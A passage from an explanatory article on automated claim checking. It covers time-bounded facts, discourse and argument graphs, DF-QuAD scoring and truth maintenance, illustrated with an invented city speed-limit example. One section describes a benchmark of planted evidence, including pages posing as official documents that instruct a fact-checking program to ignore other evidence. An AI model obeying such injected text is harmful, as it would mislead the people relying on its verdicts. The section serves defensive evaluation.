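RangeFC predicted the ends of intervals better but their starts worse. Its overlap of 0.661 came from the best of five training runs, which averaged 0.655. For political roles, where intervals tend to be short, TemporalFC scored slightly higher (0.417 against RangeFC's 0.406).

RangeFC's errors are too large for most checks of current facts. Some very long intervals raise the average, but even for statements that lasted two to five years, RangeFC missed the start by about 13 years on average, so it couldn't date a speed limit that lasted 18 months. Its predictions also come from patterns in the embeddings, with no source that a reader could check. They could help an editor find dates that look wrong, but they aren't evidence for a verdict.

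### Checking the order of events

Some claims give few dates and depend on the order of events. "Arden raised the limit to 40 km/h and then lowered it to 30" describes two changes that both happened, but in the wrong order. A program that checks each change separately would accept the claim.

*ChronoFact*, by Barik, Hsu and Lee (2024), describes a system that checks the order as well. It takes a written claim and evidence sentences, then does the following:

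1. It extracts the events in the claim and the evidence, along with any dates.
2. It scores how relevant each piece of evidence is to each event in the claim, averaging the similarity of the whole event, its words and its dates.
3. It labels each event supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence.
4. A language model puts the events in chronological order, and a trained network judges whether the order in the claim matches the evidence.
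5. A final network gives the verdict. Its training pushes it towards a simple rule: every event and the order must have support for the claim to pass, and one refuted event or a wrong order refutes it.

One claim in their tests was that Yossi Yona became a professor before he joined the Left Camp of Israel, a political party. The evidence confirmed both events but showed that he joined the party while he was a student. ChronoFact refuted the claim, but TACV, an earlier system from the same group, had accepted it. *Evidence-Based Temporal Fact Verification* (2024) introduced TACV, which looks for evidence that matches a claim in both time and meaning but judges events one at a time.

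Repeated events cause a different mistake. Georgi Andonov played for the football club Botev Plovdiv from 2002 to 2006 and again in 2009. TACV used the first spell as evidence against the claim that he returned in 2009. A system checking claims against a graph of Arden could make the same mistake if the city lowered the limit to 30 km/h again in 2027, so the graph needs a separate statement for each period.

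To train and test ChronoFact, Barik and colleagues built ChronoClaims from dated Wikidata facts. GPT turned the facts into claims of three to five events, and the researchers made false versions by changing the order of the events. They report macro F1, a score out of 100 that balances wrong acceptances against missed cases and weights each label equally. ChronoFact scored 85.5 on the 3,735 test claims, compared with 63.4 for TACV and 61.9 for GPT-4o. Without the network that judges order, its score fell to 76.9. The final network still received the events in sequence, so this drop may understate how much order contributed.

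ChronoFact's lead was smaller on claims that the researchers hadn't created for this purpose. On T-QuanTemp, a set of real-world claims about time, ChronoFact scored 65.7 and GPT-4o scored 53.1. On two sets based on Wikipedia, the lead was between two and five points. ChronoFact's score on ChronoClaims is high partly because that set has only two labels, true and false, while the other sets also have one for insufficient evidence.

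Barik and colleagues examined 50 of ChronoFact's errors on ChronoClaims and attributed 82% to claims with no explicit dates. The rest came from events with several dates of different precision, such as "from 2009 until October 22, 2010".

### Testing the dates in an answer

A model can give the right answer with the wrong dates. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a model correctly named the current king of Sweden but gave the wrong start date for his reign. A test that checked only the name would miss the error.

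TDBench checks both a model's answer and the date the model relied on. It starts from a database table in which each row has a start and an end date, and generates a query using one of Allen's 13 relations between time intervals. GPT-4o then turns the query into an ordinary question. For example, one query asks for the Brazilian president whose term ended four months before 1 May 2019. The model under test has to name Michel Temer and give the date his term ended, 1 January 2019. The database supplies the correct answer and date, and a second language model checks whether the response contains the right date. In a manual review, this second model's judgments were correct 91.1% of the time, and GPT-4o had translated 91.5% of the queries correctly, so errors in both steps add some noise to the scores.

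On questions about current facts from Wikipedia, eight models gave the right answer 56.9% of the time on average, but both the right answer and the right date only 35.2% of the time. More than a third of the correct answers came with a wrong or missing date. On questions about laws on same-sex marriage, the average fell from 83.5% to 40.7% when the date also had to be right. All eight models are now old, with GPT-4o among the strongest, so the size of the gap may have changed. The results are still a good reason to treat each date in an answer as a separate claim.

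Kim and colleagues also asked questions that had no answer, such as which US president's term ended exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. One model answered Bill Clinton, whose term ended on that date. GPT-4o handled 62.4% of such questions correctly, and Mixtral-8x7B 7.8%.

Giving the models retrieved Wikipedia passages didn't reliably help. On questions that required several steps, such as naming the president of the country that hosted a particular Olympic Games, retrieval improved four of the models and worsened the other four. GPT-4's score fell from 67.2% to 35.4%. Kim and colleagues found that the passages were often about the right subject but the wrong time. The second step of an interval check prevents this mistake.

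### Retiring old facts

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. Its memory system has to update facts constantly, such as when a user mentions a new job or address. *Zep*, by Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), describes a commercial memory service built on a temporal knowledge graph. All five researchers work for the company that sells the service.

Zep stores each message with the time the user sent it. A language model extracts facts and uses that time to convert phrases such as "two weeks ago" into dates. Each fact has four timestamps: two for the start and end of the period when it holds, and two for when the system created it and marked it as expired. A language model then compares each new fact with similar stored ones. If two facts contradict each other and their periods overlap, Zep ends the old fact's period at the start of the new one's.

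Suppose a user writes on 15 October, "The limit in Arden's centre went up to 40 on 1 September." Zep should add the new limit, record that the old one stopped being valid on 1 September, and mark the old record as expired on 15 October. Zep's guide, *What Is a Temporal Knowledge Graph?*, says the system doesn't delete the old fact. An agent can therefore still find that the limit was 30 km/h in 2024. Each fact also links to the original message, so a person can check where it came from.

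Other memory systems follow a similar design. According to *GASim* (2026), a graph version of the memory system Mem0 keeps outdated relationships but marks them as invalid. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a system that stores event times, recording times and validity intervals so that an agent can query the graph as of a given date.

Zep has two weaknesses for checking claims. It relies on a language model to identify contradictions, so it can miss one or mark a fact as ended when it was still true. Rasmussen and colleagues also state that new information always takes priority, which works when messages arrive in the order of the events they describe. But if a user pastes in an old article about the 30 km/h limit during November 2025, applying this rule literally would record the 40 km/h limit as ending in March 2024, before it began. A program can avoid this by comparing the start dates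 first.

Zep's published results are for questions about past conversations. It answered 94.8% correctly on the Deep Memory Retrieval test, compared with 93.4% for an earlier system, MemGPT. On the harder LongMemEval test, it improved accuracy by up to 18.5% over the comparison systems and cut response times by 90%. Neither test's results directly measure how often Zep sets an end date correctly, or separate the effect of the graph from that of putting dates beside the facts.

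*Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves memories. The search methods in the Zep paper match meaning, keywords and nearby nodes. The text given to the model lists dates beside each fact, and the model has to work out which facts apply. A checker should instead filter facts by valid time before comparing values.

### End dates and decay by age

Explicit end dates work only if someone enters them. An alternative is to trust a statement less as it gets older. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, use the formula

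V = exp(−β × age)

where V is the validity of a piece of evidence and β sets how quickly it decays. A new item has a validity of 1. The full version also multiplies V by the reliability of the source. If a model uses several pieces of evidence, the one with the lowest validity limits the confidence of the conclusion.

The right β depends on the type of fact. When Syed and colleagues tested this on medical records, a β of 0, which means no decay, worked best for diagnoses, and 0.05 worked best for laboratory results. A potassium reading from six months ago may be a poor guide to a patient's level today, even though it didn't become false on a particular day.

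But speed limits change suddenly, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't represent sudden changes. For news, they set β to 0.001. If age is in days, a page from 1 March 2024 about Arden's new limit would have a validity of 0.58 on both 31 August 2025 and 1 September, the day the statement became false. By the middle of December, its validity would be 0.52. An end date represents the change exactly, but until 15 October a graph with no end date would have given the old limit without indicating any uncertainty.

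The formula was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 897 questions about news, and Syed and colleagues scored each answer by the least valid passage the model had used. They evaluated the scores with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their score reached 0.479, slightly worse than chance, while the model's own stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at 0.556.

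Syed and colleagues explain that the benchmark supplied only passages already selected as relevant. The validity scores therefore varied little, which could explain a result near 0.5. They also report that the method flagged 84 of the 341 answers that were wrong despite high confidence (24.6%). This is lower than the 29.4% it flagged among all answers.

In another of their experiments, the model answered 45.0% of the questions correctly with ordinary search by meaning. Favouring the newest passages reduced this to 38.1%. Favouring passages close to the date the question asked about raised it to 48.8% when the researchers supplied that date. A question about 2019 needs evidence about 2019, however old that evidence is. When a program had to find the date in the question, it succeeded for only 37.8% of questions, and the model answered 45.9% correctly.

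Decay did better at ranking facts for forecasts. On 330,827 queries about world events, it raised the average of 1/rank for the correct answer from 0.197 to 0.293, while ranking by recency alone lowered it to 0.105. For checking claims, decay is probably best used to decide when to look for newer evidence. Chronofy requests fresh data instead of giving an answer when validity falls below a threshold.

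### Missing ends, vague dates and late updates

An empty end date can mean that a statement is still true or that nobody recorded when it stopped being true. TDBench treats a row with no end date as current, which is safe only if someone keeps the table up to date. Qamar and colleagues excluded every statement that lacked a start or end date and left open-ended intervals to future work, so their results don't cover the statements that matter most for checking present-tense claims.

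One remedy is to store the date someone last confirmed the statement. If an editor last confirmed Arden's 30 km/h limit on 1 August 2025, a check on 1 October could return *not settled after 1 August* instead of *supported*. However, a program would then leave many true claims unsettled until someone confirmed them again. How long a confirmation should last depends on the relation, and a decay rate is a reasonable way to model this.

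Vague dates need a range. If a source gives the date the limit fell as "spring 2024", the graph can store 1 March as the earliest possible start and 31 May as the latest. A claim about June is then *supported*, and a claim about April is *not settled*. If the graph stored only the year, both 30 and 40 km/h would be valid in 2025, and the graph would appear to contradict itself again.

The claim can also be less precise about time than the graph. "The limit was 30 km/h in 2025" is true of the first eight months and false of the last four. A program can return *supported* for January to August and *contradicted* for September to December, but it shouldn't choose one reading of "in 2025" without saying so. Relative dates must be counted from the right starting date. In a republished article, for example, "last month" may mean the month before the original appeared.

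A late update can make earlier verdicts wrong, and dependency records are needed to find the conclusions that relied on those verdicts. Recording both kinds of time narrows the search. In the Arden example, the late entry could only have affected verdicts that the program gave before 15 October about dates from 1 September onwards.

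## Linking claims to evidence for and against

The claim about Arden's speed limit can be settled by looking up the stored value for the right date. No stored value settles the other claim in the model's sentence, that lowering the limit cut injuries by 22%. Suppose a checker finds three documents. A city report gives average monthly injuries before and after the change. A newspaper article repeats those figures. A university study compares months with equal traffic before and after the change and finds no fall in injuries. The first two documents support the claim, and the third is evidence against it.

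### Questions, claims and evidence

A discourse graph stores these relations as edges. According to OASIS Lab's *What is a Discourse Graph?*, its main units are moves in a discussion, such as questions and claims, instead of papers. The lab's founder, Joel Chan, also worked on software that builds such graphs from a researcher's notes, which Chan, Akamatsu and colleagues (2024), in *Steps Towards an Infrastructure for Scholarly Synthesis*, describe in detail. The software starts with four types of node:

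- a question that someone wants to answer;
- a claim, which proposes an answer;
- a piece of evidence, which is one specific result;
- a source, which is the document that contains the result.

Evidence can inform a question, and it can support or oppose a claim. Users can add further types of node and relation.

Separate nodes for claims and evidence are useful when results seem to disagree. Chan and colleagues give the example of research on bad behaviour in online forums. In one study, viewers in a chat on the streaming site Twitch behaved better after a moderator banned someone. In another, Reddit users did not reduce their hate speech after the site quarantined their forums for it. Both results could be correct, since one concerns a ban on an individual and the other a restriction on a whole community. A reader can work this out only if each result has its own node, with details of how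 the researchers obtained it.

Arden's graph has one question, one claim and three pieces of evidence:

| Node | Type | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lower limit reduce injuries in Arden's centre? | Question | |
| Lowering the limit cut injuries by 22%. | Claim | Answers the question |
| Injuries averaged 18 a month before the change and 14 after it (city report). | Evidence | Supports the claim |
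| Injuries averaged 18 a month before the change and 14 after it (newspaper). | Evidence | Supports the claim |
| Injuries did not fall between months of equal traffic (university study). | Evidence | Opposes the claim |

A checker with only the first two pieces of evidence might return *supported*. With all three, it would return *not settled*, and a reader could see which documents disagree. However, a claim may have no opposing evidence in the graph because nobody has tried to refute it.

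### From policy debates to research notes

Discourse graphs descend partly from tools for policy debates. Horst Rittel's Issue-Based Information System (IBIS) divides a debate into issues, positions on each issue, and arguments for or against each position. In Arden, the issue might be what speed limit to set, one position would be 30 km/h, and the drop in injuries would be an argument for it. In the 1980s, a program called gIBIS let groups map debates this way on computers. Chan and colleagues report that its users found the categories helpful, but also wanted to add their own and to enter half-formed ideas before categorizing them.

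The micropublications model, which Tim Clark, Paolo Ciccarese and Carole Goble published in 2014, applies a similar approach to biomedical research. It links each claim to its evidence, the methods behind that evidence and the people who made the claim.

Several research communities, including Alzforum, a website for Alzheimer's researchers, tried tools of this kind. Those systems are no longer active, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody measured their effects. They suspect that changes in funding were partly to blame. They also argue that the main obstacle to the approach is a shortage of people and convenient tools to build the graphs.

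### What happened when researchers built them

Chan and colleagues tried to make the graph a by-product of ordinary note-taking. Their software is an extension for Roam Research, a program for notes in which any bullet point can link to any other. It works as follows:

1. The user takes notes as usual.
2. When a passage seems important, the user selects it and chooses a type, such as "evidence". The extension creates a page for the new node, and its title includes the type and the source.
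3. The user writes an outline in which a claim has the words "Supported By" beneath it, followed by the evidence. The extension recognises this pattern and adds a *supports* edge.
4. The user can then search the graph, for instance for all evidence that informs a question but opposes a particular claim.

The study covered the extension's use from August 2021 to March 2024 and involved direct contact with 48 people. In November 2022, an estimated 30 people were using the extension each day. Of the 41 people who answered a survey that autumn, 23 were current users, and 14 of those were academic researchers.

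People used the extension for more than literature reviews. A PhD student in Shanghai mapped the argument of a paper on diagnosing cancer of the larynx, and a researcher in international law collected governments' positions on a possible treaty. Matthew Akamatsu, a cell biologist and one of the paper's authors, added nodes for hypotheses and results so that his lab could record its own experiments. One PhD student, turning his own results into nodes at Akamatsu's request, found that he had confused, forgotten or duplicated some of them.

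Users made many nodes but few explicit relations. Four people who shared their graphs had created an average of about 1,400 nodes each. Users often indented one note under another instead of writing "Supported By", and relied on memory or context to interpret the link. One PhD student's graph had almost no relations, but she said this didn't matter because she could still find what she needed.

Many evidence nodes were also empty placeholders, with no excerpt from the paper or description of the method. A feature that displayed the number of relations beside each note slowed Roam so much that most people stopped using the feature. Some users' colleagues preferred other programs. An investment firm that had built its own version left Roam mainly because it lacked features for teamwork, such as version control and comments.

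Academic careers are a further obstacle, according to *Discourse Graphs and the Future of Science*, an interview involving Kalil, Miyazono and Akamatsu. Akamatsu expects many established researchers to resist moving away from journal articles because their careers depend on publishing them. Evan Miyazono, who led a research team at the technology company Protocol Labs, adds that scientists would have to become comfortable sharing results earlier.

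The field study shows that some people will build these graphs if the software fits their habits. But the participants already used Roam, and the researchers were studying their own software, with funding from Protocol Labs. The researchers did not compare the graphs with ordinary notes or test whether users reached more accurate conclusions.

The missing relations would be a bigger problem for checking claims than they were for taking notes. Someone who indents the university study under the Arden claim may remember that the study counts against it, but a program that reads the notes later can't determine whether the study supports or opposes the claim.

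### Graphs that language models build

A language model could add the missing relations. In the interview by Kalil and colleagues, Akamatsu describes early attempts to have GPT-3 label the questions, claims and evidence in papers. Newer systems extract whole arguments.

Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, describe a program that extracts arguments from a set of documents and lets a person edit them. It uses six roles from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. The Arden claim could fill them as follows:

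| Role | Purpose | Arden example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement in question | Lowering the limit cut injuries by 22%. |
| Grounds | The evidence | Injuries fell from 18 to 14 a month. |
| Warrant | The reason the evidence is relevant | Nothing else that affects injuries changed. |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | The city planned no other safety measures that year. |
| Qualifier | A limit on the claim | This applies only to the city centre. |
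| Rebuttal | A reason the claim may fail | Injuries did not fall between months of equal traffic. |

A rebuttal in GroundWork can challenge the claim, the grounds or the warrant. The university study challenges the warrant, because someone could accept that injuries fell from 18 to 14 a month and still deny that the lower limit was the cause.

GroundWork splits each document into passages and has a language model label their roles. The model then checks the warrants against the claims and grounds, and a further step checks that the source text supports the grounds. The program keeps this extracted graph fixed and copies parts of it into a second graph, where the user develops the argument. The language model can suggest changes to the second graph, but they take effect only if the user accepts them. This limits the damage from bad suggestions if the user reads them carefully.

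Vink and colleagues demonstrate GroundWork with a redesigned cancer drug. The program found 16 pieces of evidence for the claim that the drug helped patients when added to an existing treatment, and 4 against. A simple count would have favoured the claim, but 12 of the 16 came from four studies in mice. In the clinical trial, tumours shrank in 27.7% of patients who received both drugs, compared with 36.0% of those who received only the existing treatment. No document stated the warrant that results in mice would carry over to people, so GroundWork marked it as inferred.

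Vink and colleagues evaluated GroundWork with only four professionals from their own networks, who watched guided demonstrations lasting about an hour. They did not compare it with a chatbot or plain documents, and they report no figures for how accurately it extracts arguments. The professionals did identify an important limitation of the label "supports", which doesn't indicate how much a piece of evidence should count. A lawyer explained that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs rulings from lower courts, and an immunologist would not treat papers without peer review as established evidence.

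Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Cave*, describe a program that gives such weights automatically. It scores a research paper in four steps:

1. A language model turns the paper into a graph of up to 16 nodes. There are ten roles, including hypothesis, method, evidence, counterevidence and conclusion.
2. AI agents search the web for information about each node and rate it from 0 to 1 on six measures, such as the credibility of the sources and the rigour of the method.
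3. The program reduces its trust in a node if the nodes it depends on scored badly.
4. It combines the results into a score for the whole paper. A strong path from a hypothesis to a conclusion raises the score, and an argument that would collapse without a few links lowers it.

One of the rules available for the third step bases trust in a statement on the weakest node that leads to it. This makes sense if the statement depends on all of those nodes, as a conclusion depends on each of its premises. It makes less sense for separate pieces of evidence, because adding a weak newspaper article to a strong city report would reduce trust in the Arden claim even though the report would be as strong as before.

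Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues tested the program on 104 papers in economics, computing and psychology that were already labelled good, neutral or bad. After they adjusted its settings on these same papers, it scored a randomly chosen good paper higher than a randomly chosen bad one 76% of the time. The result may be lower on new papers. Further adjustment raised it to 77%, but they saw signs that the program was fitting the quirks of this collection.

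The test doesn't show whether the graph helped. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues did not compare their program with any other method, and a language model that simply read each paper might have done as well. The labels also applied to whole papers, so they could not be used to check whether the model had drawn the right edges. About 97% of the graphs passed an automatic check, which covered only whether they used permitted roles, referred to existing nodes and contained no loops. Scoring a paper typically took 65 minutes and cost about $0.15.

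### What "supports" covers

Miyazono points out in the interview by Kalil and colleagues that a discourse graph lets a reviewer question one link without judging the whole paper. Whether the link holds depends on what "supports" means. Sarkar and colleagues distinguish several relations that people often group under that word, including quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction and inference that needs extra assumptions.

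Suppose the Arden report contains the sentence "Injuries averaged 14 a month, down from 18 a month in the previous year." In a loose sense, it supports all of these statements:

| Statement | Type of support | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The report says, "Injuries averaged 14 a month". | Quotation | The wording |
| There were about 14 injuries each month. | Paraphrase | The meaning |
| Injuries fell by 22%. | Deduction | The arithmetic: (18 − 14) / 18 |
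| Injuries fall when cities lower their limits. | Generalisation | Whether other cities had similar results |
| Lowering the limit cut injuries by 22%. | Inference with an assumption | Whether something else caused the fall |

Some questions also require a standard that the source doesn't supply. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a company is "doing well" based on its quarterly report. The model has to select a standard, such as growing revenue or high profits. A claim that Arden's lower limit was "a success" would raise the same problem.

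These distinctions would improve Arden's graph. A checker could add the claim "Injuries fell by 22%" between the city report and the causal claim. The new claim is *supported*, while the causal claim is *not settled* because the university study opposes only that one. A single *supports* edge from the report to the causal claim would hide this difference in status.

Sarkar and colleagues have not yet tested their categories. They propose asking people to label examples to see whether different readers choose the same category. If readers often disagreed about whether a sentence was a paraphrase or an inference, a more detailed set of edges could make the graph less reliable.

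### Deciding which arguments survive

Argumentation frameworks offer a way to reach a verdict once the graph is complete. Phan Minh Dung introduced the standard version in 1995. It consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which others, and it leaves out their content. A set of arguments is acceptable if no argument in it attacks another and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks one of its members.

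More than one set can meet these conditions. A cautious checker can find the arguments that it has to accept as follows:

1. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks.
2. It rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. It accepts any argument whose attackers it has rejected, then returns to the second step.
4. It stops when nothing changes and leaves the remaining arguments undecided.

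Suppose argument A is "Injuries fell after the change, so the lower limit cut injuries." Argument B is "Injuries did not fall between months of equal traffic, so the lower limit did not cut them." If B attacks A and nothing attacks B, the checker accepts B and rejects A. Suppose the city then replies with argument C, "The study compared too few months to detect a fall." C attacks B, so the checker accepts C, rejects B and accepts A again, even though nobody has produced new evidence for A.

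If A and B attack each other and there is no C, the checker accepts neither, which corresponds to the verdict *not settled*. The result therefore depends on whether someone draws one arrow between A and B or two. The framework doesn't determine which is correct, and a language model drawing them could easily get it wrong.

Dung's framework also has no *supports* relation and treats every attack as equally strong, so an anonymous blog post that nobody has answered defeats a careful study that it attacks. Later versions add support and give each argument a number for its strength.

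### Scoring the Arden claim

One rule for combining such numbers is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. Each claim or piece of evidence starts with a base score between 0 and 1, which represents how credible it is before the program considers anything linked to it. The program combines the scores of all the supporting items into one number, S:

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

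Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores of the individual items. It combines the opposing items into a number, A, in the same way. If there are no items on one side, that side's number is 0. The program then adjusts the claim's base score, b:

- If S is at least as large as A, the new score is b + (1 − b)(S − A).
- If A is larger, the new score is b − b(A − S).

Equally strong evidence on both sides leaves the base score unchanged. Stronger support moves it towards 1, and stronger opposition moves it towards 0.

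Suppose the Arden claim has a base score of 0.5 and each of the three documents has a score of 0.6. The result depends on whether the newspaper counts as a separate piece of evidence:

| Supporting evidence | S | A | Score of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| City report and newspaper | 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84 | 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.62 |
| City report only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50 |

The newspaper adds no new information about injuries, but it moves the claim from evenly balanced to more likely than not. If a checker returned *supported* for any score above 0.6, the newspaper alone would change the verdict.

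S has the same formula as the probability that at least one of several independent events will happen, so it treats every supporting item as a separate reason to believe the claim. The scores are not probabilities unless someone has calibrated them. In this example, 0.6 is invented, so a result of 0.62 doesn't mean the claim has a 62% chance of being true.

### When sources copy each other

To avoid counting the same evidence twice, a checker has to find out where each document got its information. For example, a newspaper article based on a city report may cite the report or repeat its wording. If it does neither, identical figures and a later publication date suggest copying. The checker can then link the article to the report with a relation such as "repeats", instead of linking it directly to the claim, so that the article stays in the graph but no longer raises the claim's score.

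If the newspaper's reporters had obtained hospital records and counted the injuries themselves, the article would contain separate evidence and should have its own *supports* edge. A rule that ignored every newspaper would lose that evidence.

Sources can also be partly independent. Suppose a second university team analysed the city's injury records with a better method and also found a fall. Its analysis would be new, but any mistake in the records would affect both results. One rough solution is to give the second study a lower score. With a score of 0.2 instead of 0.6, the study would raise the Arden claim's score from 0.50 to 0.54 instead of 0.62. DF-QuAD doesn't provide a way to choose the lower score, so someone would have to justify it.

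Removing a source is a simple way to see how much depends on it. In another demonstration of GroundWork, Vink and colleagues use documents from a lawsuit over a mass shooting in Texas. The victims' families argued that the US Air Force had contributed to the deaths by failing to report the gunman's criminal record. When the user set aside one inspector general's report, half of the supporting evidence disappeared, and most of the rest came from two documents. If a checker removed the city report and everything that repeats it, the Arden claim would have no supporting evidence left.

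Copying can distort simpler scores too. Chan and colleagues experimented with a "robustness" score, a weighted sum of a claim's supporting claims, evidence and sources. They suggest that it could also subtract for opposing evidence. Unless the user marks the copies, each one raises the claim's score.

### When someone plants the evidence

People can exploit this weakness by publishing many pages that make the same false claim. Low scores for unknown websites offer limited protection. If someone adds 20 pages to the Arden graph, each with a score of 0.1, alongside the city report and the university study, the pages and the report together give S = 1 − 0.4 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.95. The score of the claim then rises from 0.50 to about 0.68, which is higher than it was with the newspaper, whose score was 0.6.

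Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *GPE* (GEO Poisoning Evaluation), a benchmark that measures how planted evidence affects fact-checking programs. GEO, or generative engine optimisation, means writing web pages so that AI search systems are more likely to find and cite them. Companies can use it for publicity, but it also helps people who want to spread false information.

The claims cover politics, entertainment, science, health, history and everyday life. An AI agent collects web documents and looks for evidence for and against each claim. It is instructed to avoid articles that merely retell the same original source. A language model then suggests one of six labels: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain. People read the evidence and confirm or change the label.

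Wang and colleagues then add four kinds of misleading document:

- fluent, persuasive passages that lead a language model towards the wrong verdict;
- documents that argue for a chosen wrong label, usually the opposite of the correct one;
- real documents with an important detail changed, such as a date, a name or a quantity;
- pages that pose as official documents and instruct the program to ignore all other evidence.

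An altered copy of Arden's report might give the later average as 17 injuries a month instead of 14. Its layout, style and most of its contents would still be correct, so a program that rated credibility by appearance would probably accept it.

The benchmark changes only the type and amount of misleading evidence, keeping the claim, the correct label and the original documents the same. A researcher can therefore attribute a drop in accuracy to the planted documents rather than to harder claims. Wang and colleagues tested several fact-checking methods and found that planted evidence made them less reliable, in ways that a test with clean evidence would have missed. They also found trade-offs with efficiency.

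Existing fact-checking methods were not designed to handle planted documents. Wang and colleagues discuss SAFE, which splits an answer into small facts and searches for each one, and RAFTS, which builds a case for and against a claim before judging it. Considering both sides is a good defence against a one-sided search, but planted documents can supply the arguments for either side, so a program would also need to assess where each document came from.

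The benchmark includes a knowledge graph that could help with this. It connects claims and evidence to the people, organisations, events and publishers involved, and Wang and colleagues offer it for future research on how misleading evidence spreads. The graph merges documents that have the same web address or identity and groups pages by publisher, which would show if one website had supplied evidence for many false claims.

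It might not catch the copying in Arden, because the newspaper has its own publisher and web address. A program would have to compare the article with the city report or follow the article's references. To check the altered report, the program could fetch the original from the city's website and compare the figures.

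## Tracking assumptions and withdrawing what rests on them

A checker that finds an altered or mistaken document also has to find every conclusion that relied on it, which it can do using dependency records.

Suppose the Arden report takes its injury figures from police records. Those figures show a fall only if the police recorded injuries in the same way before and after the limit changed. A checker could add this assumption and store the following records:

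| Statement | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The city report gives 18 injuries a month before the change and 14 after it. | The document itself |
| The police recorded injuries in the same way in both years. | Assumption |
| Injuries fell by 22%. | The report's figures and unchanged police recording |
| Nothing else that affects injuries changed. | Assumption |
| Lowering the limit cut injuries by 22%. | The fall in injuries and the assumption that nothing else changed |
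| The limit in December 2025 is 40 km/h. | The dated entry in the graph |

If we set aside the university study for now, the causal claim stands. Then someone discovers that the police stopped recording minor injuries in April 2024, and the checker withdraws the assumption about recording. "Injuries fell by 22%" loses its support, and so does the causal claim. The claim about the speed limit stands, because no chain of links connects it to police records. Injuries may still have fallen, so the verdict on the two injury claims becomes *not settled* rather than *contradicted*.

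### Recorded justifications

Programs have kept records of this kind since the 1970s. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes one of the best-known designs. One program draws conclusions, and a separate truth maintenance system stores the reason for each one, called a justification, and works out which conclusions are currently supported.

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) summarises how Doyle's system works. Every statement is either "in", meaning the system currently believes it, or "out". A basic justification has an inlist and an outlist, and it is valid if every statement on the inlist is in and every statement on the outlist is out. A statement is in if it has at least one valid justification.

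The outlist lets the system accept an assumption until there is evidence against it. For example, "The police recorded injuries in the same way" could have an empty inlist, and an outlist containing "The police changed their recording". When someone enters the news about minor injuries, the system proceeds as follows:

1. "The police changed their recording" becomes in.
2. The justification for unchanged recording is no longer valid, so that assumption becomes out.
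3. "Injuries fell by 22%" had the assumption on its inlist, so it becomes out.
4. The causal claim becomes out for the same reason.

If the news turns out to be wrong, the system reverses the same steps and restores both claims. It also rejects circular support, so two statements that justify only each other are both out.

### Listing the assumptions behind each statement

Doyle's system keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer objected that this makes it hard to compare two plausible explanations, because the system has to drop one before considering the other. One of his programs worked out the function of an electronic circuit from its diagram by comparing several possible answers and choosing the right one.

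His solution was to give each statement a label that lists the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Suppose Arden's hospital also counted injuries and found a 22% fall. "Injuries fell by 22%" would then have two independent grounds, and its label would be:

{report accurate, police recording unchanged}, {hospital count accurate}

In the causal claim's label, each set also includes the assumption "nothing else changed". The system counts a statement as holding if it currently accepts every assumption in at least one of the sets in that statement's label. If the checker withdraws the assumption about police recording, the set with the hospital count is still complete, so both claims stand.

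The system keeps the labels short by dropping any set that contains a smaller sufficient set. It also stores combinations of assumptions that lead to a contradiction, which de Kleer calls nogoods. For example, if the university study's traffic counts show that traffic fell after the change, "the traffic counts are accurate" and "nothing else changed" form a nogood. The causal claim doesn't hold under any set that includes both. The claim that injuries fell is unaffected because it doesn't rest on either assumption.

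The disadvantage is that n assumptions can form 2ⁿ sets, which is more than a million for 20 assumptions, although the labels store only the smallest sets that matter. De Kleer acknowledges that his design suits tasks that need many of the possible solutions, and that it takes extra work when a program needs only one.

### Checking a model's next answer

A similar problem arises in conversations with language models when a user corrects a fact and the model later gives an answer that relies on the old one. Memory systems such as Zep can mark the old fact as ended, but they don't trace the conclusions drawn from it. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that traces them.

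A language model, called the Interpreter, turns each utterance into one or more of eight operations. An ordinary program, called the engine, then applies them to a stored map of the conversation. The examples below apply the operations to Arden:

| Operation | Main effect on the map | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Adds a record that rests on nothing else | "The report gives 18 injuries a month before and 14 after." |
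| Hypothesize | Adds a record and the records it rests on | "Perhaps the lower limit caused the fall." |
| Support | Links an existing record to new evidence | "The hospital's figures fell too." |
| Undermine | Weakens a record | "Traffic was lighter in the second year." |
| Revise | Abandons a record | "We were wrong, the police did change their recording." |
| Expand awareness | Adds a possibility that nobody had considered | "Some people report injuries online." |
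| Resolve | Marks a record as settled | "We agree that the limit is now 40 km/h." |
| Question | Adds an open question | "Why did injuries fall?" |

Each record has a standing of active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. Active and resolved records count as standing. Before the model gives an answer, the engine checks it as follows:

1. It takes the record that states the same claim as the answer. If there is none, the answer is ungrounded.
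2. It follows the links to every record that this one rests on, then to the records those rest on, and so on.
3. If it reaches a weakened or abandoned record, it stops and returns *ungrounded*. A person or program can then retry the answer, retract it or review it.
4. If every record stands, it returns *grounded* and lists them all.

This walk doesn't need a language model, and the time it takes grows at most in proportion to the size of the map.

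"Grounded" is a weaker verdict than "supported". The map accepts whatever a speaker sincerely reports as an observation, so a false statement counts as standing until someone corrects it. A hypothesis with no evidence also passes if nobody has objected to it. Unlike Doyle's system, the walk accepts circular support. In a debugging conversation that He and colleagues wrote as a test, two hypotheses support each other, and the engine does nothing about the loop except avoid visiting the same record twice.

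### The affected set

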